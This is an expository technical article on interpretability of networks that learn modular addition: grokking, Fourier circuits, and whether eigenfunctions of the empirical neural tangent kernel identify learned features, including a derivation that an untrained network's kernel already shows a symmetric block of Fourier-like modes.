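# Neural tangent kernel eigenfunctions and the Fourier circuits of networks that learn modular addition

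## Modular addition, the Fourier circuit and the tangent kernel

For a fixed whole number p, modular addition means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 5, for example, 3 plus 4 gives 2. Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail how the trained networks do it. The networks use sines and cosines of particular frequencies, a mechanism called the Fourier circuit.

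That makes modular addition a good test for methods of finding out what a network has learned. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. Reading the trained weights explains very little. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposed looking at the network's neural tangent kernel, which measures, for any two inputs, how similarly the outputs at those inputs respond to a small change of the weights. Lin takes the kernel's top eigenfunctions, the patterns over the inputs with the largest eigenvalues, as candidates for the learned features. On modular addition, researchers can compare these candidates with the known circuit.

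### The task and grokking

For a given p there are p² pairs (a, b), so the whole task fits in a table. An experimenter trains the network on some of the entries and tests it on the rest, the held-out data. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of length p with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors don't encode that 4 comes after 3, or that p − 1 is next to 0, so the network has to learn any arithmetic from the training entries.

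Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted that half almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

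The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. Near the minimum amount needed to generalize, even small cuts lengthen the delay considerably. When Power and colleagues trained networks on a related task, composing permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the table in training, each percentage point they removed increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, was the most effective remedy they tried. They also plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic and found the numbers arranged in circles or cylinders, an early hint of the mechanism.

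### A solution on paper

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave the mechanism in closed form for a much simpler network,

f(x) = W₂(W₁x)².

Here x is the one-hot vector for a followed by the one-hot vector for b, so it has 2p entries. The matrix W₁ turns x into N numbers, one for each hidden unit. The network squares each number, and W₂ combines the squares into p outputs, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the c with the largest output.

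In Gromov's solution every hidden unit has a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2 when p is odd, and three phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Write ω = 2πk/p. Up to constant factors, the unit's weights are

- from a: cos(ωa + φ₁)
- from b: cos(ωb + φ₂)
- to c: cos(ωc + φ₃)

and the phases are random except for one condition, φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

To see why this adds, follow one input through. Because the inputs are one-hot, multiplying by W₁ only looks up two weights and adds them, so the hidden unit holds cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂). Its square is

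1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The square contains the product of the two cosines, and a product of cosines is a wave in a + b plus a wave in a − b. These waves are the sum modes and the difference modes. The output weight then multiplies everything by cos(ωc + φ₃), which turns the sum mode into

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃).

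In the first of these two waves the phase condition removes the phases altogether. Every other term in the output keeps a random phase.

The last step is to add up the hidden units. With p = 5 there are two frequencies, and for a = 3 and b = 4 the phase-free waves contribute as follows.

| c | (a + b − c) mod 5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
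| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Both waves peak at c = 2, the correct answer, and partly cancel at every other c. For any odd p, the sum over all frequencies is (p − 1)/2 at c = a + b and −½ at every other c, so it is a spike at the correct answer plus a constant.

The leftover waves with random phases cancel only on average. Their total grows roughly like the square root of N, while the spike grows like N, so the formula needs a wide network and becomes more accurate as width increases. In this solution, extra hidden units repeat the same frequencies with new phases and add no new features.

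Gromov also examined trained networks to see whether training finds similar weights. With both plain gradient descent and AdamW, an optimizer that includes weight decay, the trained weights were periodic at the expected frequencies, and the quantity φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered sharply around zero across hidden units. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the exact solution does, presumably because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random ones. However, the hidden units' weights were less concentrated on single frequencies than in the exact solution.

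In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for the cosines. They studied the same kind of quadratic network, started from very small weights. While a hidden unit is small, it hardly affects the error, and gradient descent mostly rotates its weights toward the direction that correlates best with the part of the target the network does not yet reproduce. They proved that in each of the best directions, all three weight vectors are cosines of the same frequency, with phases related by a condition of the same form as Gromov's. Their analysis assumes training on the full table, with no held-out pairs, so it does not address the delay in grokking.

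### The transformer's version

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 input pairs, and it generalized after roughly 10,000 passes over that data. A transformer has more parts than Gromov's network. An embedding matrix turns each input symbol into a vector, an attention layer moves information between positions, a layer of 512 hidden neurons transforms the result, and an unembedding matrix produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer.

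The mechanism is a close relative of Gromov's:

1. The embedding maps a and b to sines and cosines at a few frequencies ω = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply these together to obtain cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), by the usual addition formulas.
3. The output matrices combine them with cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) into cos(ω(a + b − c)) and add up the frequencies, so that the score peaks at the right c.

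The main difference is that the trained network uses only a few frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of the 56 possible frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they called its key frequencies. Four networks trained from other random starting points, or seeds, used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. A few frequencies are enough because the correct answer only has to get the highest score. One frequency alone would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two waves removes the near tie.

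Nanda and colleagues also found that the matrix mapping neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with a remainder under 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. When they projected the neurons' activity onto these directions, they got cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), each explaining more than 90 percent of the variance along its direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had over 85 percent of their variance explained by a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

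They then deleted individual frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one key frequency considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes), while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. The mechanism is called a circuit because these deletions show that the network depends on the waves, which a correlation between activity and cosines would not establish.

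Repeating the same deletions at earlier points in training shows what happens during the long plateau. In this run the network memorized its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the key frequencies damaged training performance more and more while test performance stayed poor, so the circuit formed gradually, well before the jump in test performance. Weight decay then removed the memorized solution, and test loss fell. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their transformers without weight decay or some other regularization, whereas Gromov's quadratic network grokked under plain gradient descent, so whether grokking needs regularization seems to depend on the set-up.

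Tracking the circuit in this way requires already knowing it. The quantities used are usually called *progress measures*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and grokking is the controlled setting where this has worked most completely. A method based on the tangent kernel would be attractive partly because one can compute the kernel without knowing any frequencies in advance.

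### The tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel as a way to follow training in terms of the network's outputs, with the weights in the background. For a network with one output f(x) and weights W_μ, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ) (∂f(x′)/∂W_μ),

the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs. If the gradients at x and x′ point the same way, a weight change that raises the output at one raises it at the other. If they are orthogonal, a small training step on x′ leaves the output at x alone. With the weights that an actual network has at a given moment of training, K is the empirical tangent kernel, or eNTK. A network with p outputs has one such kernel for every pair of outputs. Since K is a sum over weights, it also splits into pieces, one per weight matrix, and each piece is a layerwise kernel.

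The kernel appears as soon as one works out a single step of gradient descent. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over the training examples x_α with targets y_α. With step size η, each weight changes by

ΔW_μ = −η Σ_α (f(x_α) − y_α) ∂f(x_α)/∂W_μ.

For a small step the output at any input x changes by Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ) ΔW_μ, plus terms of order η². Substituting the first expression into the second gives

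Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ_α K(x, x_α) (f(x_α) − y_α).

If the training step is small enough, each training example changes the network's output at x in proportion to the example's error and to the value of the tangent kernel between that example and x. This holds for any differentiable network, trained or untrained.

Now restrict x to the training examples and collect the errors in a vector r. The step becomes r → (I − ηK) r, where K is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per example. Such a matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors v_i with K v_i = λ_i v_i, and here no λ_i is negative. Suppose that K stays the same from step to step. The part of the error that lies along v_i then shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ_i at every step, so that after t steps a fraction

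(1 − ηλ_i)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλ_i t)

of it remains. With η = 0.1, fifty steps reduce the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 to about half a percent of its starting value. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01, 95 percent is still there.

An eigenvector assigns one number to each example, so it is a function on the examples, called an eigenfunction. It extends to a new input through a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the examples, with the eigenvector's entries as weights.

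### Two ways to train

The preceding argument assumes that K stays the same during training, and Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in a particular limit. If the layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, and the signals between layers are scaled down by the square root of the width, the kernel at the start converges to a fixed formula and remains constant during training. Training under squared error then amounts to regression with this fixed kernel.

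Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted rates on images of handwritten digits. The target differed from the network's starting function only by a multiple of the kernel's second eigenfunction, so the theory predicts that the network's function moves in a straight line toward the target, with the error shrinking exponentially at a rate set by that eigenfunction's eigenvalue. They trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer, and the wider ones stayed closer to the line. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, and Jacot and colleagues suggested that the kernels of these networks had grown during training.

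Large width is one way to keep the kernel fixed, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the deciding factor is the scale of the output. If a model's output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only slightly to fit the data, so the gradients, and therefore K, barely change. For a model whose output starts at zero, they proved that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs differ from those of the linearized model by an amount of the same order. They named this lazy training, and it is also known as the kernel regime. In the opposite case, the feature-learning or rich regime, the kernel changes substantially and the formulas for a fixed kernel no longer describe the run as a whole.

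Most practitioners prefer to avoid the kernel, or lazy, regime. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard image-recognition networks toward it, performance fell to a level no better than some classical linear methods. For networks that learn modular addition, the regime depends largely on the set-up. Gromov's network divides its output by the number of hidden units, which is the borderline scaling for two-layer networks in the analysis of Chizat and colleagues, so widening it does not make it lazy. Kunin and colleagues control the regime through the size of the starting weights. Very large weights give the kernel regime, and small ones give the stepwise learning of Fourier features that they analyze. Lin states that neither of the modular-addition networks in her study is in the lazy regime.

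### Why eigenfunctions might be features

In the kernel regime there is a theorem to lean on. With K fixed and an output that starts at zero, the fully trained function is

f(x) = Σ_α,β K(x, x_α) (K⁻¹)_αβ y_β,

which is a combination of the kernel's eigenfunctions, and training fits those with large eigenvalues first. It is fair to call them the network's features. They are, however, features that it had from the start, since the architecture, the inputs and the starting weights determine K before any label has come into play.

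Two conjectures extend beyond that regime, where the theorem does not apply. The first, sometimes called the empirical NTK hypothesis, is that kernel regression using the trained network's kernel, computed from its final weights, should closely approximate the function the network computes. Several groups have examined it. The second, proposed by Lin, is that the kernel's top eigenfunctions line up with features a person can interpret, even if the kernel does not reproduce the whole function. In her paper, which appeared in October 2025 and which she revised in May 2026, Lin calls this an empirical conjecture with a theoretical motivation and says that she extrapolated the kernel far beyond where anyone has shown it to be valid.

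There is still some reason to expect it to work, because the formula for a single step does not need a fixed kernel. At the end of training, the top eigenfunctions are therefore the output patterns that a small change in the weights can alter most easily. In Gromov's network, the derivative of an output with respect to one of its weights in W₂ is the squared value of the corresponding hidden unit. The layerwise kernel of W₂ is therefore the inner product of the hidden activity at two inputs, and its top eigenfunctions are the main patterns of variation in that activity. If the hidden layer is full of waves in a + b, they should appear among these eigenfunctions. The layerwise kernel of W₁ also involves the output weights, so it contains information that the hidden activity alone does not.

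Ranking the kernel's eigenfunctions by eigenvalue could also help separate the features that matter to a network from the detail one can ignore. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) list this ordering as one candidate in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research agenda co-written by Lin. They read gaps in the eigenvalue spectrum as a sign that many directions count as small fluctuations for the task. They present this as a conjecture and warn that other natural orderings may not agree with it.

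There are two reasons not to expect too much from the kernel's eigenvectors. First, a large eigenvalue shows that an output pattern is easy to change, not that the network relies on it. Lin describes her results as correlational, whereas Nanda and colleagues could claim a circuit because performance collapsed when they deleted frequencies. Second, sines and cosines are unsurprising in this task. Adding 1 to every a and subtracting 1 from every b leaves all the sums unchanged, and shifting a alone only relabels the answers. A kernel matrix that is unchanged by such shifts has sines and cosines as eigenvectors, whether or not the network has learned to add.

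## How an eigenfunction is compared with a Fourier frequency

A researcher can check whether a kernel's top eigenfunctions match the known circuit by writing both as lists of numbers over the same inputs and measuring how closely the lists agree. Most of this is routine linear algebra, but a few choices limit what the researcher can conclude from a high score.

### From the kernel to its eigenvectors

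The researcher first picks N inputs and evaluates the kernel on every pair of them. For the quadratic network, Lin used all p² inputs (a, b), both training and held-out, so N is 841 in her main example, where p = 29. The training examples alone would be the natural choice for studying how training proceeds, since only they enter the gradient step.

On the full grid of p² pairs, with p odd, Fourier modes of different frequencies are exactly orthogonal, and so are modes in any two of a, b, a + b and a − b. On a random half of the 841 pairs, two different modes of unit length typically have an inner product of about 0.03. These small overlaps add up over many modes, so the full families of a and a + b, which do not overlap on the full grid, would overlap by roughly 1 out of a maximum of 28. A standard procedure can make the vectors orthogonal again, but they are then no longer pure frequencies.

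With one kernel for every pair of the network's C outputs, the result is an array of size N × N × C × C. For p = 29 that is about 595 million numbers. Eigenvectors belong to matrices, so the researcher has to reduce the array to two dimensions, and there are several ways to do it:

- A per-class kernel keeps a single output and gives an N × N matrix. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) works with kernels of this kind.
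- A trace kernel, which *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) uses to save computation and memory, adds up the per-class kernels. Their average has the same eigenvectors.
- A flattened kernel keeps everything and arranges it as one matrix with NC rows, 24,389 of them for p = 29.
- A sum-of-logits kernel, which *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) proposes, first adds the outputs together and then takes the kernel of that single number.

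An eigenvector of a flattened kernel has one entry for each combination of input (a, b) and output c, so one would have to compare it with waves in all three variables, such as cos(ω(a + b − c)). Lin's summary of her work, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), describes flattening the kernel for a different toy problem, in which a small network stores more features than it has hidden units. For modular addition, she compares eigenvectors of length N with functions of a and b.

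In the limit of infinite width the choice makes no difference, because the blocks for different outputs vanish and the per-class kernels become identical. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* reports that these blocks do not vanish at finite width, and in Gromov's quadratic network the choice can matter a great deal. Each output has its own weights in W₂, so for that layer the per-class kernels are identical and the other blocks are zero. The outputs share the weights in W₁, however. In Gromov's exact solution, each hidden unit's output weights cos(ωc + φ₃) sum to zero over all c, so the outputs sum to zero whatever W₁ is. The sum-of-logits kernel for W₁ is therefore zero everywhere, although the network adds correctly and its per-class kernels for W₁ are not zero.

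The researcher can also restrict the kernel to the weights of one layer, which helps when the eigenvalues differ greatly in scale between layers. In Lin's transformer they differ by orders of magnitude, so the full kernel mostly reflects the layer with the largest eigenvalues, and the layerwise kernels are more informative.

The last step is to compute the eigenvectors and keep the m with the largest eigenvalues. A spectral cliff, where the eigenvalues drop sharply, is a natural cutoff, but without one the choice of m is partly arbitrary. The constant function can take up one of the m places, but it adds nothing to the match because it is orthogonal to every wave.

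### The overlap score

On the Fourier side, the researcher computes cos(2πka/p) for each of the N pairs and divides the resulting vector by its length. The vector for the sine goes with it, because the phase of a wave in a trained network is arbitrary and

cos(ωa + φ) = cos φ cos(ωa) − sin φ sin(ωa).

The frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, and their sines differ only in sign, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. Each has one cosine and one sine, so the full family of functions of a has p − 1 members, or 28 for p = 29.

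For one eigenvector and one feature, the obvious measure is the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors when both have length 1. Squaring it and adding the values for a cosine and its sine gives the squared similarity with the best-fitting phase. The overlap score extends the sum to a whole set of eigenvectors u₁, …, u_m and a whole set of features v₁, …, v_n, each orthonormal:

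S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

The sum is 0 when the two subspaces are orthogonal, and equals the smaller of m and n when one contains the other. Some papers, such as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), divide by that number to get a score between 0 and 1, but Lin reports the sum itself, which has the advantage that it roughly counts the shared dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the same sum to compare parts of language models, and show that the count is exact when both subspaces take their basis vectors from the same orthonormal set.

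Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. S is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, which are found by matching the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the closest pair orthogonal to those, and so on. A score of 14 out of 28 could mean that half the directions agree perfectly and the other half are orthogonal, or that every direction is off by 45 degrees. The individual angles would distinguish the two cases, but they are less useful as a summary. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tried several measures on random subspaces. Those that depended strongly on single angles soon fell to almost zero as the number of dimensions grew, but the overlap did not, because it averages over all the angles.

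The score also does not use the eigenvalues, so the first eigenvector has the same weight as the fifty-sixth. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this a strength, since a weighted score can depend mostly on a few dominant directions. But equal weighting makes the choice of m important, because adding eigenvectors never lowers the score, and any kernel gets a perfect score when all N are included.

### What chance would give

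A random unit vector in N dimensions has N squared coordinates that add up to 1 and are equal on average. Its squared projection onto a fixed n-dimensional subspace is therefore n/N on average, and m orthonormal vectors with random directions together give

E[S] = mn/N.

Fernandez and colleagues prove this for subspaces of equal dimension. Lin compared blocks of 56 eigenvectors with families of 28 functions on 841 inputs. For these sizes, the formula gives 56 × 28 / 841 = 1.86, and her two controls with random vectors gave 1.83 and 1.80.

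Chance scores vary little around this average. Yamagiwa and colleagues give a formula for their spread when the dimensions are equal, and the corresponding formula for dimensions 56 and 28 gives a standard deviation of about 0.06. A score of 3 would therefore be about eighteen standard deviations above chance while missing nearly nine tenths of the family. Fernandez and colleagues found the same gap between significance and size when they measured the overlap between a network's largest weights and the directions in which its loss curves most. In their largest network, the overlap reached about a thousand times the chance level, yet they concede that their overlaps could be called small in absolute terms.

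Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat, because nobody expects a kernel's top eigenvectors to be random functions of the 841 pairs. If a block instead consists of four random functions of a, each with mean zero, it can be compared with the waves in a at two chosen frequencies. There are 28 independent mean-zero functions of a, so the expected score is 4 × 4 / 28 = 0.57 out of 4. This is a better baseline for a claim about particular frequencies than the 0.02 given by the formula for random vectors on the whole grid.

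### Why single eigenvectors can mislead

If two eigenvectors v and w have the same eigenvalue λ, then

K(αv + βw) = λ(αv + βw),

so every mixture of the two is an eigenvector as well. The matrix determines the plane that contains them but not any particular pair of directions in it, and the computer's choice depends on details of the software. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) found that two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy, tend to return eigenvectors of the same matrix that differ in sign or in the choice of basis.

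If shifting the input a leaves a kernel unchanged, some of the kernel's eigenvalues must be equal. Shifting an eigenvector of such a kernel gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and shifting a cosine gives a mixture of the cosine and its sine, so the two must share an eigenvalue. This is harmless because it leaves only the phase undetermined.

Ties between different frequencies cause more trouble. If all 28 modes in a had the same eigenvalue, a typical eigenvector would be a mixture of all of them, with a cosine similarity of around 0.19 to each. Comparing eigenvectors with waves one at a time would then find no good match, even though the 28 eigenvectors span the same space as the 28 waves. Near-ties have a similar effect, because a small disturbance of the matrix mixes two eigenvectors roughly in proportion to the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between their eigenvalues.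 If a large gap separates the whole block's eigenvalues from the next ones below, the subspace stays stable even when the individual eigenvectors do not.

This is why Lin scores whole blocks. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, she describes a match up to modest rotations, and for the quadratic network she uses a rotation that sorts the directions in a block by frequency. The overlap score does not change under any rotation within either subspace, so it cannot show whether the kernel itself separates the frequencies.

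### What a perfect score against a full family means

The full Fourier family of a has p − 1 members. A function of a is a list of p numbers, and requiring their mean to be zero leaves p − 1 degrees of freedom. For odd p, the Fourier family therefore spans the space of mean-zero functions of a, so any other basis of that space would get the same score.

The case p = 5 is small enough to check by hand. There are two frequencies and four waves. Now take a spike, a function that is 1 at a = 0 and 0 at the other four values, and subtract its mean. The result is 0.8 at a = 0 and −0.2 elsewhere, which is exactly

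0.4 cos(2πa/5) + 0.4 cos(4πa/5).

Four such spikes, at a = 0, 1, 2 and 3, span the same four-dimensional space as the waves. A network that looked up each value of a, with no periodic features, could have a kernel block made of spikes. The scores below compare these blocks with blocks of waves.

| Functions in the kernel block | Score against both frequencies | Against k = 1 | Against k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
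| Cosine and sine at k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes at a = 0 and a = 1 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| All four waves | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four spikes | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A block of four waves and a block of four spikes span the same subspace, so they get identical scores in every column. A block of two waves and a block of two spikes get different scores only in the columns for single frequencies. A score can therefore show that a network uses particular frequencies only if it is measured against those frequencies alone and the block is too small to contain all the frequencies.

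The same argument applies to the sum modes. Their full family spans every mean-zero function of the correct answer, (a + b) mod p. A perfect score against this family is still informative, because the one-hot inputs don't group pairs with the same sum. It shows that changes in the weights easily produce output patterns that depend only on the sum. However, a network that had learned to group the pairs without sines and cosines could get the same score, so showing that the network contains a Fourier circuit requires other evidence, such as Gromov's analysis of the weights.

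### What a detector would have to do

A method for finding circuits should find none in a network that has none. For modular addition, the obvious tests are untrained networks and networks that have memorized their training pairs without generalizing. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many candidate features of which only a few are active at once, have done badly on a similar test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores for how well the features reconstructed the activity and how well an automatic procedure could explain the features. They recommend routinely comparing against randomized networks. The tangent kernel needs that comparison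 at least as much, because of the symmetry of the addition table.

A detector should also identify the key frequencies without being given them in advance. If the researcher takes the frequencies from the weights and then scores the kernel against them, a high score confirms something already known. The kernel has to give waves at the key frequencies larger eigenvalues than the rest, so that a Fourier transform of the leading eigenvectors identifies those frequencies. This would be a demanding test, because the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer are one of about 3.8 million possible sets of five.

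Finally, the kernel should do better than methods that need less computation. A Fourier transform of a transformer's embedding matrix picks out the key frequencies without computing gradients, and Lin uses it to find the frequencies against which she scores the kernel. Principal components of the hidden activity also need less computation, and for W₂ in Gromov's network they are nearly the same as the kernel's eigenvectors. The Fourier transform has an advantage in this task that it would lack in most others, because the researcher already knows to look for waves.

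## An untrained network whose kernel already shows Fourier modes

The tangent kernel seems to fail the comparison with an untrained network. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, Lin trained the quadratic network at p = 29, with 512 hidden units, on 70 percent of the addition table. At the end of training, the spectrum of the full kernel has two cliffs of 56 eigenvalues each. The second appears only when the network generalizes, but the first is already there before training starts.

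The full Fourier families of a and b have 28 functions each, so together they also number 56. In the trained network, the first block of eigenvectors has an overlap score of 27.54 out of 28 with the family of a. Lin concluded that the network's use of Fourier features "could perhaps have been predicted at initialization". If so, the kernel could be used to predict a circuit as well as find one, but the origin of the block supports a weaker conclusion.

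### Where the block comes from

Lin traces the block to the layerwise kernel of W₁. For one output of the network, this kernel is

K₁(x, x′) = 4 (x · x′) Σ_k w_k² h_k(x) h_k(x′),

where h_k(x) is the value in hidden unit k before squaring, and w_k is that unit's weight to the output. The factor x · x′ does not depend on the weights. Each input uses only two columns of W₁, one for a and one for b, and two inputs have a column in common only if they have the same a or the same b. For the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 6), K₁ is exactly zero whatever the weights are.

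The rest of Lin's explanation relies on symmetry. In an untrained network, the nonzero entries off the diagonal are all about the same size, so shifting every a, or every b, by the same amount hardly changes the kernel. A kernel with this symmetry has waves as eigenfunctions. The argument is correct, but averaging over the random weights gives the exact eigenvalues and shows a much larger symmetry.

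Write δ(a, a′) for the number that is 1 when a = a′ and 0 otherwise, so that x · x′ = δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′). For the input (a, b), a hidden unit holds the sum of two random weights, q_a + r_b. If all the weights in W₁ are independent, with mean zero and the same variance, products of two different weights average to zero. The average of h_k(x) h_k(x′) is then proportional to δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′) as well. Independent output weights contribute only a constant factor, so the expected kernel is proportional to

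(δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′))² = δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′) + 2δ(a, a′)δ(b, b′).

It equals 4 for an input with itself, 1 for two different inputs with the same a or the same b, and 0 for all other pairs.

We can find eigenvalues on the full grid by applying this kernel to a function g(a) that depends only on a and has mean zero. The first term sums g over the p inputs with the same a, which gives p·g(a). The second sums g over the p inputs with the same b, which gives zero because g has mean zero. The third gives 2g(a). The total is (p + 2)g(a), so g is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue p + 2, whatever its shape. Mean-zero functions of b alone have the same eigenvalue. For a constant function, the first two terms each give a factor of p, and for a function with mean zero along every row and column of the addition table, both vanish.

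| Functions | Number | Eigenvalue | Number at p = 29 | Eigenvalue at p = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2p + 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Of a alone or of b alone, mean zero | 2(p − 1) | p + 2 | 56 | 31 |
| All the rest | (p − 1)² | 2 | 784 | 2 |

This reproduces the cliff, with 56 equal eigenvalues followed by a drop from 31 to 2. Lin also mentions a single leading eigenvalue much larger than the others, presumably that of the constant. She repeated the experiment at p = 19, 23 and 31 and found one cliff each time before the network generalized. Its size, counted in eigenvalues, followed her formula 4⌊p/2⌋, which equals the 2(p − 1) in the table when p is odd.

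The kernel of W₂ has a similar block at the start. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, worked out its average for the same architecture. Up to a constant factor, it is

4 + (κ − 1)(δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′)) + 4δ(a, a′)δ(b, b′),

where κ is the kurtosis of the weight distribution, the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for Gaussian weights and 1.8 for uniform ones. The same calculation as before gives functions of a or b alone the eigenvalue (κ − 1)p + 4, and gives the last group the eigenvalue 4. With Gaussian weights and p = 29 these are 62 and 4, the same ratio as for W₁. The block vanishes only if κ = 1, when all the weights have the same size and differ only in sign.

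### Any relabelling leaves the kernel unchanged

The expected kernel depends only on whether a equals a′ and whether b equals b′, so the order of the numbers does not matter. Every entry stays the same if we swap 3 and 17 wherever they occur in the first position, or if we shuffle all 29 numbers in the first position and separately shuffle those in the second. There are about 8 × 10⁶¹ such relabelings, of which 841 are shifts of the two inputs.

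Symmetry under every relabelling forces all the mean-zero functions of a to share one eigenvalue, so the kernel does not single out waves. If shifts were the only symmetry, different frequencies could have different eigenvalues, and the kernel would then single them out. Lin attributes the near-equality of the eigenvalues in the block to the shift symmetry, but in an untrained network only the larger symmetry explains it.

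Sines and cosines are therefore one basis among many for this block, and spikes at single numbers would do equally well. Lin's rotation, which sorts the block by frequency, does not change this. It orders directions by how much they change between neighbouring inputs, using the sum of (v(a, b) − v(a + 1, b))² over the grid and the corresponding sum for b. The smoothest functions by this measure are slow waves, followed by faster ones. The procedure would return the same waves from any basis of the block, including spikes. The order of the numbers enters only through Lin's choice of a and a + 1 as neighbours.

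Another task calls for another order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3 before they return to 1, so multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding their positions in this list. The natural waves for multiplication are waves along the list. One of them has the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the value 0 at the number 0. In terms of the usual waves it is a mixture of both frequencies,

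0.76 sin(2πa/5) + 0.47 sin(4πa/5).

It has mean zero, so in the untrained kernel it has the eigenvalue p + 2 = 7, exactly like cos(2πa/5).

For any prime p, the nonzero numbers form a cycle of length p − 1 in this way. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports experiments on both addition and multiplication modulo 113. For multiplication, the cycle has length 112 and its own Fourier decomposition. There is usually more than one possible starting number, called a generator, but *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proves that the choice does not affect whether a matrix has the cyclic symmetry. If listing the rows and columns by the powers of one generator makes the matrix constant along its diagonals, so does listing them by the powers of any other.

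The symmetry is so large because the inputs are one-hot. Kunin and colleagues also trained a network on inputs in which the number a is a fixed pattern of length 20 shifted by a places. The pattern was a sum of cosines at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The inner product of the patterns for a and a′ depends on a − a′. Shifting both numbers by the same amount preserves it but most relabellings do not, so the untrained kernel can give different frequencies different eigenvalues. Here the researchers built both the order of the numbers and the unequal strengths into the inputs. A one-hot vector is the special case in which every frequency has equal strength.

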